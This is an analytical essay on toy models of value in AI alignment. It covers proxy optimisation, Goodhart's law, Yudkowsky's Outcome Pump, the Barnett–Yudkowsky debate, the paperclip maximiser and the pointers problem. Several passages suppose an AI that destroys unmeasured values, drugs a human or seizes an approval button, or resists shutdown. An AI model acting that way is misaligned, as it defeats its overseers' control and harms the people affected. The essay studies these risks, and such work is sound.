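# Toy models of value in AI alignment arguments: what they show and where they mislead

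## What a toy model of value is and what it can be used to show

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what people want. Many of its arguments rest on a toy model of value, a small and deliberately unrealistic model in which a few named quantities stand for everything people care about. An agent in the model maximises either the correct formula for combining these quantities or an imperfect copy of it. Researchers use such models to study what happens when a machine pursues something close to, but not the same as, what its makers intended.

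*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, gives a compact example. Suppose that only happiness and beauty matter, and that a single number can express the amount of each. A state of the world is then a pair of numbers, and its goodness is their sum. Beauty is hard to measure, so the people in charge tell an agent to maximise happiness alone. The agent may be able to add happiness for a while without reducing beauty, but because resources are finite, at some point it can add more only by reducing beauty. Its instructions leave beauty out, so it continues until there is none left. The final world can have a lower sum of happiness and beauty than the one the agent started from.

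A few terms describe all models of this type. A *utility function* gives each state of the world a number for how good it is. Happiness and beauty are its *components* (the technical papers also write "features" or "attributes"). *True utility* is the function that represents what people care about, and the *proxy* is the imperfect copy that the agent maximises. The *feasible set* contains every state the agent can reach. In Neth's version, a state belongs to it if its cost stays within a budget and no component falls below its *lower bound*, the lowest value that component can take. The *optimiser* is whatever process changes the state of the world to raise the proxy. It faces no uncertainty, and the model doesn't describe how it reasons. Neth notes that it is controversial whether real AI systems are utility maximisers at all, but sets the dispute aside.

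True utility can include fairness, justice or anything else that makes one state better than another, and nobody has to be able to write it down. The model assumes only that a true utility function exists and that the proxy differs from it.

### Six parts on which the conclusion may depend

In the example, the agent follows its instructions exactly, and the world can still get worse. Changing any of six parts of the model might change that result.

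The names of the components matter. If they are called "happiness" and "beauty", most readers will agree at once that losing beauty is a disaster, but if they are called x and y, readers need another reason to think so. The *combining rule*, which turns the components into one number, also matters. Neth adds them. If he multiplied them, a world with no beauty would be worth nothing, however happy its inhabitants. The limits on what is possible matter too, because without scarcity the agent would have no reason to trade beauty away, and with a high enough lower bound on beauty it could not trade much.

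Proxies can also be wrong in different ways. The agent in the example has a *subset proxy*, which leaves out a component of true utility. A *tradeoff proxy* includes every component but gives them the wrong relative weights, as when nobody knows how much weight happiness and beauty deserve and the designers count them equally. Neth also mentions proxies that share no component with true utility, where people care about one thing but measure another that usually accompanies it.

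*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the agent concentrates outcomes on the states its function rates highest. An agent under weak pressure might stop after a few easy gains in happiness, leaving most of the beauty intact. The last part is the source of the agent's values. In the example, somebody gave the agent a formula with a term missing. Whatever a present-day language model ends up pursuing comes from its training, not from a formula for human values written by its developers.

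The usual reason for expecting the copy to be imperfect is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A million repetitions of the digit 1 have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. *Complexity of Value*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and rationality, claims that human values have high complexity in this sense and can't be summed up in a few simple rules. It supports this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, which includes life, health, knowledge, friendship, adventure and good reputation, and ends in "etc." A long list is some reason to think that a short formula will miss things, but it doesn't measure Kolmogorov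 complexity, and the term means little more in this argument than "hard to compress".

The expectation that optimising an imperfect copy will do harm goes back to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its publication count. Research improves at first, but time is limited, and eventually the department floods the journals with variations of the same paper. Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb drawn from cases like this, and a toy model can be used to work out the conditions under which it holds.

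### What so simple a model can explain

These models are all false if taken literally, and the people who use them know it. Much of science also relies on such models, and philosophers have asked what anyone learns from them. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, give three marks of a toy model: it idealises heavily, it represents very few causes, and it concerns some phenomenon in the world. They see a continuum between toy models and other models. Some idealisations omit things (the happiness-and-beauty model leaves out friendship), and others distort them (it treats happiness as a single exact number).

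One defence of idealised models is that the modeller can remove the idealisations step by step. A textbook model of the Earth's orbit includes only the Sun and the Earth. It is wrong, but Newtonian mechanics shows how to add the Moon and the other planets, and the predictions improve as they are added. The philosopher Ernan McMullin based an account of scientific explanation on this procedure. *Models and Explanation* (Bokulich 2017) reports that he insisted on a theoretical justification for the corrections. On his account, adjusting a model just to fit the data counts against it.

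Toy models of value do not have that kind of backing. Decision theory supplies the mathematics of maximising a utility function but, as Neth stresses, not the function itself. Modellers also have no well-confirmed theory from which to work out how to add the missing human values, or how far a trained system departs from a perfect maximiser. In the terms used by Reutlinger and his co-authors, these models are therefore "autonomous" rather than "embedded" in a theory. They give a similar example, a model of incomes in which agents have no characteristic except how much money they hold. Pairs of agents meet at random, pool their money and split it by chance, much as colliding molecules exchange energy. The mathematics is well confirmed in physics, but physics is not a confirmed theory of trade. Later modellers let agents hold back some savings, and the model then fitted the income data better.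 Toy models of value can't be improved in this way, because nobody has a data set of true utility to fit them to.

A different defence treats a toy model as a *minimal model*, one that isolates the cause that matters. In the philosopher Michael Strevens's version, modellers use false assumptions to indicate which factors make no difference. Bokulich describes a related idea from Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, that an idealisation is harmless if correcting it would hardly change the predicted value. A false assumption is instead a *load-bearing simplification* if replacing it with a more realistic one would change the conclusion. This defence requires someone to show that the omitted factors make no difference, and a modeller cannot show that by omitting them. Philosophers also disagree over whether minimal models isolate anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*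 cites an argument that minimal models in economics do not pick out any real factor.

The standard example in this debate is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation, which Sugden (2000) describes in *Credible Worlds*. One scatters dimes and pennies over an eight-by-eight grid, leaving some squares empty, and counts a coin as content if, for example, at least a third of its neighbours are of its own type. Each discontented coin moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content, and this continues until no more coins move. Sharply separated blocks of dimes and pennies tend to form, even though the rule for contentment is mild. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same result. He doubts, though, that the grid isolates anything, because Schelling invented it and it is hard to see what one could seal off in a real city like Norwich to produce a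 checkerboard.

Reutlinger and his co-authors conclude that Schelling's model gives a *how-possibly* explanation. It shows how segregation could arise among people without strongly racist attitudes, which refutes the claim that it could not. A *how-actually* explanation would identify the causes at work in Chicago or Detroit, and neither the model nor the evidence they had settles what those were. Philosophers disagree about whether the two kinds of explanation answer different questions or differ only in how much evidence supports them. Bokulich traces the distinction to William Dray, who in the 1950s held that how-possibly explanations answer a separate question, why an event need not have been surprising. Robert Brandon later treated them as how-actually explanations that still lack enough evidence. If Brandon is right, experiments on trained systems could gradually turn a toy model of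 value from a how-possibly explanation into a how-actually one. If Dray is right, some of these models are complete once they show that something can happen, and it is a mistake to expect more of them.

Sugden thinks Schelling meant to make a claim about real cities, not only about what is possible, and that George Akerlof likewise meant to make a claim about real markets with his 1970 model of used-car sales. In Akerlof's model, sellers know the quality of their own cars and buyers know only the average. No car sells at any price, even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Real used cars do sell, so Sugden reads the result as an extreme form of a real tendency. The total loss of beauty could be read the same way, as an exaggeration of a real tendency for whatever goes unmeasured to decline.

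But on Sugden's account, the step from the model to the world is inductive. A proof covers the model with all its other settings held fixed, while the claim people care about covers settings nobody has modelled. Credibility justifies the step, to the extent that anything does. The model should describe a world that could be real, given what we know about how causes work, as a realistic novel does. A department that chases its publication count is very credible by that test. An agent that maximizes a single number over every reachable state of the universe is much less familiar, and its credibility depends on what one believes about AI systems that do not exist yet.

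Nguyen (2019), in *It's not a game*, argues that toy models need no special defence. On this account, a model can represent its target accurately without resembling it, and simple models trade precision for generality. If so, "real values are not like that" is a weak objection to a toy model of value. The critic has to say which claim about the world the model supports and why that claim is wrong.

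### Four conclusions, from weakest to strongest

The weakest conclusion a toy model can support is that something is possible, such as that an agent that maximises happiness alone can leave the world worse than it found it. A single worked example proves this, but such an *existence result* doesn't show how often the bad case comes up. It is still useful, because one counterexample, even a silly one, refutes the claim that every reasonable approximation to human values is safe to maximise.

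A toy model can also support the stronger conclusion that a mechanism pushes in some direction. For example, maximising a proxy that omits a component drives that component towards its lowest possible value. Neth takes a theorem to this effect from work by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Suppose the agent has reached the best feasible state according to its proxy, and some omitted component is still above its lower bound. The agent could then lower that component and use the freed resources to increase a component the proxy includes, so the state was not the best after all. This holds for any model in which every component uses up resources and the proxy always rises with the components it includes. The theorem establishes only the direction of the change. The loss of the omitted components may or may not outweigh the gains elsewhere, and because the theorem concerns the end point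 of optimisation, it does not show how quickly the agent gets there.

The happiness-and-beauty model contains no probabilities, so it cannot show that an outcome is likely. LessWrong's page claims that a randomly chosen artificial general intelligence is highly unlikely to maximise human values. "Randomly" implies a probability distribution over possible goals. Developers do not choose goals at random, so the claim applies to real systems only if the methods they use resemble a random draw in the relevant respect. Neth's claim is more cautious. He argues that developers often train AI systems under heavy optimisation pressure, and that this makes proxy failure (his term for harm from maximising a proxy) *more* likely. One can accept that comparison without knowing how likely proxy failure is.

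The most demanding conclusion is about how much value is lost, for example that maximising this proxy would forfeit nine-tenths of the possible improvement. Neth defines two quantities needed for such a claim. Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the state the agent ends in. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the final one. If the first is positive and the second is negative, the agent has improved the world, but by less than it could have. Both quantities require differences in utility to be meaningful. A ranking of worlds is enough to support the claim that one world is worse than another, but it does not determine how much worse. A toy model can produce a precise figure, but that figure will depend on choices the modeller made for convenience, such as counting a unit of beauty as equal to a unit of happiness.

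## The Outcome Pump: literal claim, analogy, or premise in a larger argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) presents an older toy model of value than Neth's, using a story about a fire instead of a formula and a budget. In the story, someone gives a powerful device a goal that sounds harmless, and the device achieves it in a horrible way. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. People who write about alignment have cited the story for years when discussing how hard it is to give a machine the right goal, but they disagree about what it shows and even about whether it concerns AI.

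### How the device works

Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine being in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with their elderly mother still inside. The reader has an Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If someone connects it to a coin, specifies heads and flips the coin, they will see heads. The pump has no mind and doesn't take instructions in English.

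Users can also give the Outcome Pump a graded goal, using a "future function" that sets the probability of a reset for each outcome. In Yudkowsky's example, time has a 99% chance of resetting if a coin lands heads and a 1% chance if it lands tails, so the odds of tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1. If an outcome x would ordinarily have probability p(x), and time resets after it with probability r(x), its final probability is proportional to p(x) × (1 − r(x)). This product is 0.5 × 0.01 for heads and 0.5 × 0.99 for tails.

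The pump makes higher-scoring outcomes more likely, but it doesn't always produce the highest-scoring one. Yudkowsky gives the example of a mysterious machine that spits out money. To get as much cash as possible, he suggests a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100, which makes the larger payout ten times as likely to escape a reset. But if the machine would ordinarily pay $10 a thousand times as often as $100, $10 is still a hundred times as likely. How far the pump departs from the ordinary course of events depends on how steeply the future function lowers the reset probability for better outcomes. That steepness is the pump's optimisation pressure. The pump also breaks down before it can bring about anything too improbable, which limits how far it can depart.

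### The explosion and the patches

The reader holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders. The pump's scanners match it to a person in the building and extend the match to her whole body. The reader sets the future function to her distance from the building's centre, so that a reset becomes less likely the farther away she ends up, and presses Enter. The gas main explodes and hurls her shattered body into the air, rapidly increasing its distance from the centre.

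The pump has an Emergency Regret Button for such cases. Every future function automatically includes a huge penalty for outcomes in which the user presses it. Before the user can reach the button, a flaming beam falls out of the sky and kills them. The button is a second proxy because "the user did not press it" stands in for "the user has no regrets", and the first condition is also met when the user dies before pressing it.

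Distance is a proxy that shares no component with true utility, since nobody cares for its own sake how far their mother is from the middle of a building. In an ordinary fire, distance correlates with safety because she would usually get far away by taking the stairs or with a firefighter's help. The story depends on how steep the future function is, which Yudkowsky doesn't specify. Suppose that, without the pump, an ordinary rescue were ten thousand times as likely as an explosion that throws her clear. The pump would make the explosion the more likely result only if the explosion were more than ten thousand times as likely as the rescue to avoid a reset.

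Yudkowsky thinks the wish sounds safer than it is because people never consider the plans they would find appalling. He compares this to a mistake by biologists who thought only of solutions they would have used themselves, and so expected group selection for small populations to make animals restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

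If the reader adds a clause against outcomes in which the building's materials spread over too large a volume, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky then drafts a longer wish in the style of the Open-Source Wish Project, which tries to word wishes without loopholes. His draft rules out explosions, walls that crumble until the building no longer has boundaries, and a worker who carries out the mother's body after the fire has burned down. He sees no end to such patches, and compares them to programming a computer to do arithmetic by entering every sum separately. People object to blowing up the building because they foresee that their mother would die and don't want that, not because they have a stored rule against it. Each patch records one such judgement, and a complete set would need a judgement for every possible course of events.

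Adding a term for her survival would not be enough either. A rescue that leaves her badly burned is worse than one that leaves her unhurt, and being seized and carried out by a giant purple monster may traumatise her, though she would still be better off than dead. Yudkowsky then asks what may be sacrificed to save her. The family dog's life seems acceptable, but what about a convicted murderer's, or every copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor? The utility function therefore needs components for harms such as burns and trauma, and it also needs to specify how much of one valued thing to give up for another. A wish that named everything of value could still get these tradeoffs wrong.

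Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He writes that all the judgements a person would make have a Kolmogorov complexity that is finite but not necessarily small. A safe genie would need to share every value that led the person to make the wish, and with such a genie nobody would need to make wishes. He adds that a more powerful genie could satisfy the original wish by using a nuclear weapon or flinging the mother out of the Solar System.

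The story shows only that one goal fails and that a patched version of it also fails. To extend this to all wishes, the reader has to judge that the list of exceptions would never end, which is an inductive step of the kind Sugden describes.

### A short wish that might work

One LessWrong commenter argued that a sensible user could operate the pump with a very short wish: to press a button marked "I am satisfied". The user resolves to press it if the mother is safe, or if a die comes up six several times in a row. The die is meant to stop the pump from favouring very improbable ways of getting the button pressed.

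The probability of rolling five sixes in a row is 1 in 7,776. Suppose the probability that the button is pressed for a bad reason, such as a stroke that makes the user's finger twitch, is one in a million. All outcomes that end with a press keep their relative odds, so the stroke is less than 1% as likely as the five sixes, and its final probability is also below 1%. The commenter admitted that the wish raises the user's risk of a stroke, and suggested adding a password and medical monitors.

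If this works, "no wish is safe" is too strong a claim about the pump as Yudkowsky describes it. The die caps the optimisation pressure, and the button relies on the judgement of a person who already values the mother's health, the dog and perhaps the fugue. Nobody has written down that person's morality; the wish only points to it. Yudkowsky's own example of a request that would be safe to make to the right genie, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", is also a short pointer. A central issue in a later dispute between Yudkowsky and one of his critics was whether a short pointer to human values removes the difficulty of their complexity.

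### Yudkowsky's account of what the story shows

By 2023, language models could give sensible answers to questions about burning buildings, and some readers thought this refuted the story. Yudkowsky replied in a February 2024 comment that they had misunderstood it. He distinguishes what a system knows from what it prefers, and compares this to David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought". He thinks a superintelligence could obviously predict what people want done about the fire, and says he would have given the same answer in 2007.

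Yudkowsky explains that the Outcome Pump story is about how much information an enormously powerful system's preferences must contain before it would deliver what people want. He measures this in bits, each the answer to one yes-or-no question. He says the right number is somewhere between a hundred and a billion, and uses 13,333 as a placeholder. The story does not address how hard it is to get those bits into the system. It leaves open the possibility that people might just type in 13,333 answers. He chose a pump instead of an AI because the story isn't about a machine that keeps mispredicting people.

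In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" saying that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he or MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the example was "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all" and was meant to illustrate the algorithmic complexity of human values. That complexity mattered in a larger argument because it affects what one would have to get a superintelligence to want.

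A critic in the comments doubted that complexity and prediction can be separated so neatly, since algorithmic complexity is closely tied to how hard something is to learn to predict. The critic also pointed out that complexity is relative to a starting point, because the length of the shortest program for something depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes that length by no more than a fixed amount, but the amount can be enormous. If a language has a built-in function that reproduces a person's judgements, one call to the function expresses them all. The pump has only scanners, pattern matching and distances to work with, so a safe rescue takes a very long description. The description might be short for a system that already has a good model of people. A figure such as 13,333 bits therefore means little without knowing what the system already contains.

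### Barnett's argument about specifying values

Matthew Barnett had already made a more careful criticism in his 2023 LessWrong post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He accepts that MIRI never expected advanced AI to misunderstand human values, and that it always saw getting an AI to care about them as a further difficulty. But he thinks MIRI also considered it hard to produce an explicit function people could use to judge how good any outcome is, a problem its researchers called value identification or value specification. An AI's understanding of human values isn't enough to provide that function, because the AI could lie about them or stay silent.

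Barnett supports this with MIRI's own writings. A page on value identification on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered alignment, named the complexity of value as a central difficulty. In a 2016 paper, Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and traced the flood first to an objective that left out other things Mickey cares about, which makes it a subset proxy. Barnett also considers a MIRI-linked essay by Rob Bensinger, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. On Barnett's reading, the genie cares a great deal about the function its makers wrote and maximises it exactly, but ignores what they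 intended.

Barnett argues that language models are relevant evidence here. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what users meant. He expected that people could soon ask a successor whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate "human value function", about as reliable as an ordinary person. He claims that this explicit function, which MIRI thought would be hard to get, is turning out to be easier, not that GPT-4 cares about human values. If he is right, the complexity of value establishes only that an AI has to learn human values, because programmers can't write them out by hand.

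MIRI had similarly said in its 2017 technical agenda that although nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats in pictures, a system can learn to recognise them, and might learn values from data in the same way. It also warned that a system smart enough to work out the intended goal would still need its designers to make it pursue that goal. Language understanding may, however, have come earlier than MIRI expected. Barnett guesses that MIRI expected it only just before machines matched humans in general, too late to help with alignment. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not predict such language ability so early.

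Barnett thinks the function only has to match the judgement of an ordinary person, and finds the same standard in Yudkowsky's essay, which refers to the judgements "you would make". One commenter disagreed and would not use any current language model as such a rating system, because of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), invented facts and poor reasoning about edge cases. The Outcome Pump gives some reason to take this worry seriously. Distance from the building is a good guide to safety in nearly every fire, and the harm comes from a device that makes the exceptions likely. A learned function with rare errors could fail in the same way if a strong optimiser maximised it, even though it would do well in a conversation about ethics.

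### Connecting the function to an AI

Barnett replied to the note later in 2024, arguing that alignment would be much simpler if someone had a transparent function that takes a state of the world and reliably returns its value. The developer could connect this function directly to an AI, which would then only have to care about the function, not about something as complicated as human values.

Yudkowsky answered that nobody can hook up a function to an AI directly, because something physical has to embody it. His example was a human who presses a button to approve of outcomes. An AI that experiments to find out what controls the button will discover that it can drug the human or build a robot to seize the button. He wrote that even a perfect evaluator in a box would leave the larger problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to get an AI to "point at anything". The evaluator also wouldn't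 change how much has to get into the AI's preferences.

The "I am satisfied" wish has the same weakness. With the pump, bad routes to the button are accidents, and the die limits the unlikely ones. An AI that plans could make a bad route likely.

Barnett was more optimistic about supervision. He thought that human supervisors could almost always stay in control and judge an AI's outputs accurately, because evaluating work is usually easier than producing it and tools that are not agents could help them monitor the system. By this stage he and Yudkowsky were disagreeing about training and oversight, and the story of the fire supports neither position because the Outcome Pump follows its future function exactly. The story therefore assumes away the step Yudkowsky considers hardest, getting a machine to have the goal someone chose for it.

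Another participant in the thread illustrated this with an example from biology. Alice wants to grow meat from cells in a vat and estimates that she needs about 500 specific genetic variants. Bob tells her about a new formula that scores any genome for this purpose, and says the target is now simple because she can just point at the formula. Alice replies that the formula is on her computer and she still has no way to get the variants into the cells. Complexity matters to her because cells won't acquire 500 variants by chance, and the formula doesn't change that. Someone objected that this describes the situation in 2007, when nobody knew how to use what a system has learned to direct its behaviour, whereas today there are several plausible plans for doing so. The participant who wrote the example thought this changed the subject. It does, but the question it raises is the one that matters,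 which is whether the process that forms an AI's goals can use a short pointer to human values. The answer depends on how people train the AI.

The same thread contains an argument from the sheer number of possible goals, which also needs a premise about how training selects among them.

### Sorting the analogy

Others have rejected Yudkowsky's note outright. One commenter observed that the essay opens with a classification of genies and that the only genie Yudkowsky expected to meet in reality was an AI. In *Lost Purposes*, another essay from 2007, Yudkowsky wrote of people who "wish to the genie of an imagined AI" and linked to the story about the fire. Someone replied that the story does bear on AI, but that it describes a task and not any machine that might carry it out. A reviewer of Barnett's post called the note's denial implausible and preferred to read the story as a "glorious parable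 about AI and genies".

The first of these commenters added that anyone who uses a parable has to specify which of its properties carry over. For example, Jesus compared the Kingdom of Heaven to a pearl, and a listener who looked for heaven inside oysters would have misunderstood him.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse provided a way to do this. Her theory distinguishes positive, negative and neutral analogy (Carmelics, *Mary Hesse*). The positive analogy consists of the properties two things share, the negative analogy of those known to differ, and the neutral analogy of those not yet settled. Her standard example compares gas molecules to billiard balls. Molecules move and collide as the balls do but don't have their colours, and physicists can investigate the remaining properties. A shared property makes a second one likely to carry over only if there is some reason to think the two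 go together.

The table compares the Outcome Pump with AI systems in this way.

| Property of the Outcome Pump | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It affects what happens and doesn't only predict it | Shared | AI agents also act on the world |
| It has no understanding of language | Unshared | Language models interpret most requests well, and both Barnett and Yudkowsky expect more advanced systems to understand people |
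| The user enters the goal directly | Unshared | Developers of language models shape behaviour through training |
| It has a fixed physical goal, such as distance | Undecided | Current models mostly act on what users mean, but people disagree about what goals training would produce in far more capable systems |
| Its search is unlimited | Undecided | The pump can favour any outcome that physics allows until it breaks down, and nobody knows how hard future systems will search |
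| It pursues its goal exactly | Undecided | Training may give a system a different goal from the intended one, or no single goal |
| The user cannot correct it once it has started | Undecided | This depends on whether capable systems will let people shut them down or change them |

Taken as a claim about an imaginary device, the story supports Yudkowsky's statement, which Barnett accepts, that crisp physical conditions are a bad way to express what people want. Even on this reading, the claim that no wish is safe needs qualification because of the button and the die. This reading has no implications for AI.

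As a premise in a larger argument, the story supports the conclusion that a system's preferences must somehow come to reflect a great deal about what people value. Good answers from language models don't refute this, because it was never a claim about what a system can predict. Barnett's conclusion also holds. If a trained model can rate outcomes well, developers have a source of that information that they lacked in 2007. Neither conclusion settles whether alignment is easy or hard, because that depends on rows of the table that are still undecided.

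Readers who treat the story as a parable can draw two conclusions from it. The popular one is that an AI will take requests too literally, but this rests on the pump's inability to understand language, which AI systems don't share. The other is that a strong optimiser with an incomplete goal will produce outcomes nobody thought to rule out. This still holds as a conditional claim about systems that have such a goal and optimise that strongly, but it leaves open whether anyone will build one.

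Barnett suggested that Yudkowsky could avoid refutation by predicting that the trouble begins only well above GPT-4's level. He asked Yudkowsky to specify the level and proposed observations that might count against the theory, such as a model that does long computer tasks about as well as a 99th-percentile human, follows instructions as intended, and lets people shut it down. Without an answer, the claim that trouble begins above some level of capability is hard to test.

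The literal-minded genie is still a useful comparison for AI. Schneier, in *AIs as Modern Genies*, lists older versions, including Tithonus, who receives immortality without youth, and the golem of Prague, which protects its community so relentlessly that someone has to stop it. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, propose a score for the gap between what a person asks an AI to do and the person's unspoken assumptions about how it should do it. For example, a friend whom you ask for coffee will not bring a bag of raw beans or snatch a stranger's cup, although you never ruled these out. They say that none of the major benchmarks measures this gap. If they are right, the claim that language models do what people mean still lacks a standard measure.

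### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can into paperclips, also has more than one interpretation. In one, somebody tells an AI to make as many paperclips as it can, and it does so without regard for the people and the environment it destroys. In a later restatement of his argument, Barnett uses this version to illustrate a view he thinks many AI safety theorists held around 2015, that an AI would receive a specific goal and follow it to its logical extreme. He considers this a poor description of current language models, which usually follow instructions as the user intended.

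In the other version, paperclips stand for any arbitrary goal that is worthless to people, and nobody has to ask for them. The encyclopedia Arbital used the example this way to illustrate the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that AIs do not automatically do the right thing and that an intelligent agent could have a goal as pointless as making paperclips. Arbital treated the complexity of value as a separate claim. Even if paperclip maximisers are possible, building a good AI might not be especially hard if the right goal were barely more complicated to encode than the goal of making diamonds.

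The two versions call for different remedies. In the factory version, the owner could prevent the accident by giving a better instruction or using a machine that understands the existing one, so Barnett's observations about language models count directly against that version. If the paperclips stand for an arbitrary goal that emerged in training, rewording the request will not help, and the good behaviour of current models matters only as evidence about which goals training tends to produce. But this second version is less informative about real systems, because it shows that an agent with such a goal is possible without giving any reason to expect a particular training method to create one.

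## What the names of the components assume

The Outcome Pump's goal was a physical distance, which its scanners could measure. Most toy models of value instead name their components after things people care about, such as happiness. When a modeller calls a variable "happiness", readers tend to assume four things that the formula doesn't guarantee: that the quantity exists, that someone can measure it, that the word means the same in every state the agent can reach, and that the variable inside the agent rises and falls with happiness itself.

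### Replacing the names with codes

AI research already had a version of this problem in the 1970s. Programmers give the parts of a program mnemonics, names that remind them what each part is for. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised his colleagues for choosing names that described what they hoped the program did, such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He called these names "wishful mnemonics", and Mitchell (2021) quotes the main passage in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question", because the researcher still has to show that the program understands anything, and the researcher is the person most likely to be misled. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. Ireson-Paine, in a summary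 also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, notes that McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

Mitchell extends the criticism to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. By 2021, machines had beaten the human scores on a "Reading Comprehension Dataset" and a "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and one headline was that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell argued that these benchmarks tested only narrow versions of the abilities in their names, and that a system could often score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, but a benchmark's name is still not evidence that it measures understanding.

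McDermott's remedy also works on a utility function. Suppose a modeller writes

U = wellbeing + freedom

and sets a budget of 100. Each component costs the square of its level, so every extra unit costs more than the one before, and neither component can fall below zero. The world starts with 6 units of wellbeing and 8 of freedom, which uses up the budget (36 + 64) and makes U equal to 14. An agent then maximises wellbeing alone. It ends with 10 units of wellbeing and no freedom, and U falls to 10. Most readers will recognise a familiar dystopia, in which contented people decide nothing for themselves.

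With the names replaced, the utility function is U = G1 + G2. The agent maximises G1, and the world moves from (6, 8) to (10, 0). The table lists conclusions someone might draw from the original version and whether each still holds.

| Conclusion | Does it follow from G1 and G2? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drives the omitted component to its lowest value | Yes | Whatever the world spends on G2 is unavailable for G1 |
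| The world ends up worse than it started | Yes, if U is true utility | 10 is less than 14 |
| Freedom is more at risk than wellbeing | No | An agent that maximised G2 alone would end at (0, 10), and U would again be 10 |
| The loss is a catastrophe | No | U falls by 4, and nothing in the formula determines how bad that is |
| People at the end are contented but have no say in their lives | No | What life is like at (10, 0) depends on what the two scales measure |
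| AI systems will sacrifice freedom to wellbeing | No | Someone would first have to show that a real system has a goal that behaves like G1 |

The names can also give readers a reason to doubt a model. In the formula, only the budget connects wellbeing and freedom. But many people regard control over their own lives as part of wellbeing, so it is doubtful that wellbeing could reach its maximum in a world without freedom. Readers would have no reason to raise this objection if the components were labeled only G1 and G2.

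Renaming the components is therefore useful for testing a model but not for presenting one, because a model with only G1 and G2 in it isn't about anything. Restoring the original names is legitimate, but each name then needs evidence that something in the world behaves as the variable does.

### Whether the quantity exists and whether anyone can measure it

Some people value the happiness of ghosts itself, not just their own belief that the ghosts are happy. A modeller could easily add "happiness of ghosts" to a utility function and prove theorems about it. But if there are no ghosts, an AI that tried to increase their happiness would have nothing to act on.

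John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) represents a person as an agent with a causal model of the world and a utility function over the variables in that model. Most of these are *latent variables*, which the person infers rather than observes. For example, a person infers that there is a tree from the light that reaches their eyes. The things people value, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings, are almost all latent variables, so people's values are defined within a model of the world that may be wrong.

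People want the world to go well, and being tricked into thinking it is doesn't satisfy them. That suggests the inputs to their values are facts about the real world. But those inputs can't be complete physical descriptions of the world, because people had values long before they knew about quantum fields. The pointers problem is to work out which real things, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth considered it the main conceptual obstacle to alignment when he wrote the post.

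He doesn't think that every concept is like "ghost". The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree reveals something about others. Even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice this. Happiness is probably more like trees than ghosts in this respect. But a toy model needs a definite amount of happiness for every state of the world, and the usefulness of the everyday concept doesn't show that there is one.

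Even if the quantity exists, it may be impossible to measure. Wentworth values the happiness of people he will never meet. None of his choices affects them, so an AI could watch his behaviour forever without learning how much he cares. In his main example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of these worlds include a genocide in an obscure country. The person usually doesn't notice it and ranks those worlds as highly as the others, but gives a low rank to the few whose pictures include a news report of mass graves. The AI concludes that the person prefers unreported genocides to reported ones.

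Having the person rank the AI's possible actions instead would work for someone with unlimited time to think and an accurate picture of the world that included everything the AI might do. But real people can't foresee most of the consequences, and some actions may not fit their picture of the world at all. Wentworth gives the example of asking premodern people about genetic engineering.

Neth's happiness-and-beauty model implicitly assumes that its agent can measure happiness perfectly and so maximise happiness itself. A real agent would maximise something it can observe, such as survey answers or facial expressions. Its proxy would omit beauty and also replace happiness with a measurement of happiness. The model ends with a lot of happiness and no beauty, which may be too optimistic a prediction of what a real agent would produce.

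### Whether the word keeps its meaning

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence built this way might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, and that smiley faces would not fool it. In his *Reply to AIRisk*, he accused Yudkowsky of caring more about drama than truth and of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one type of neural network.

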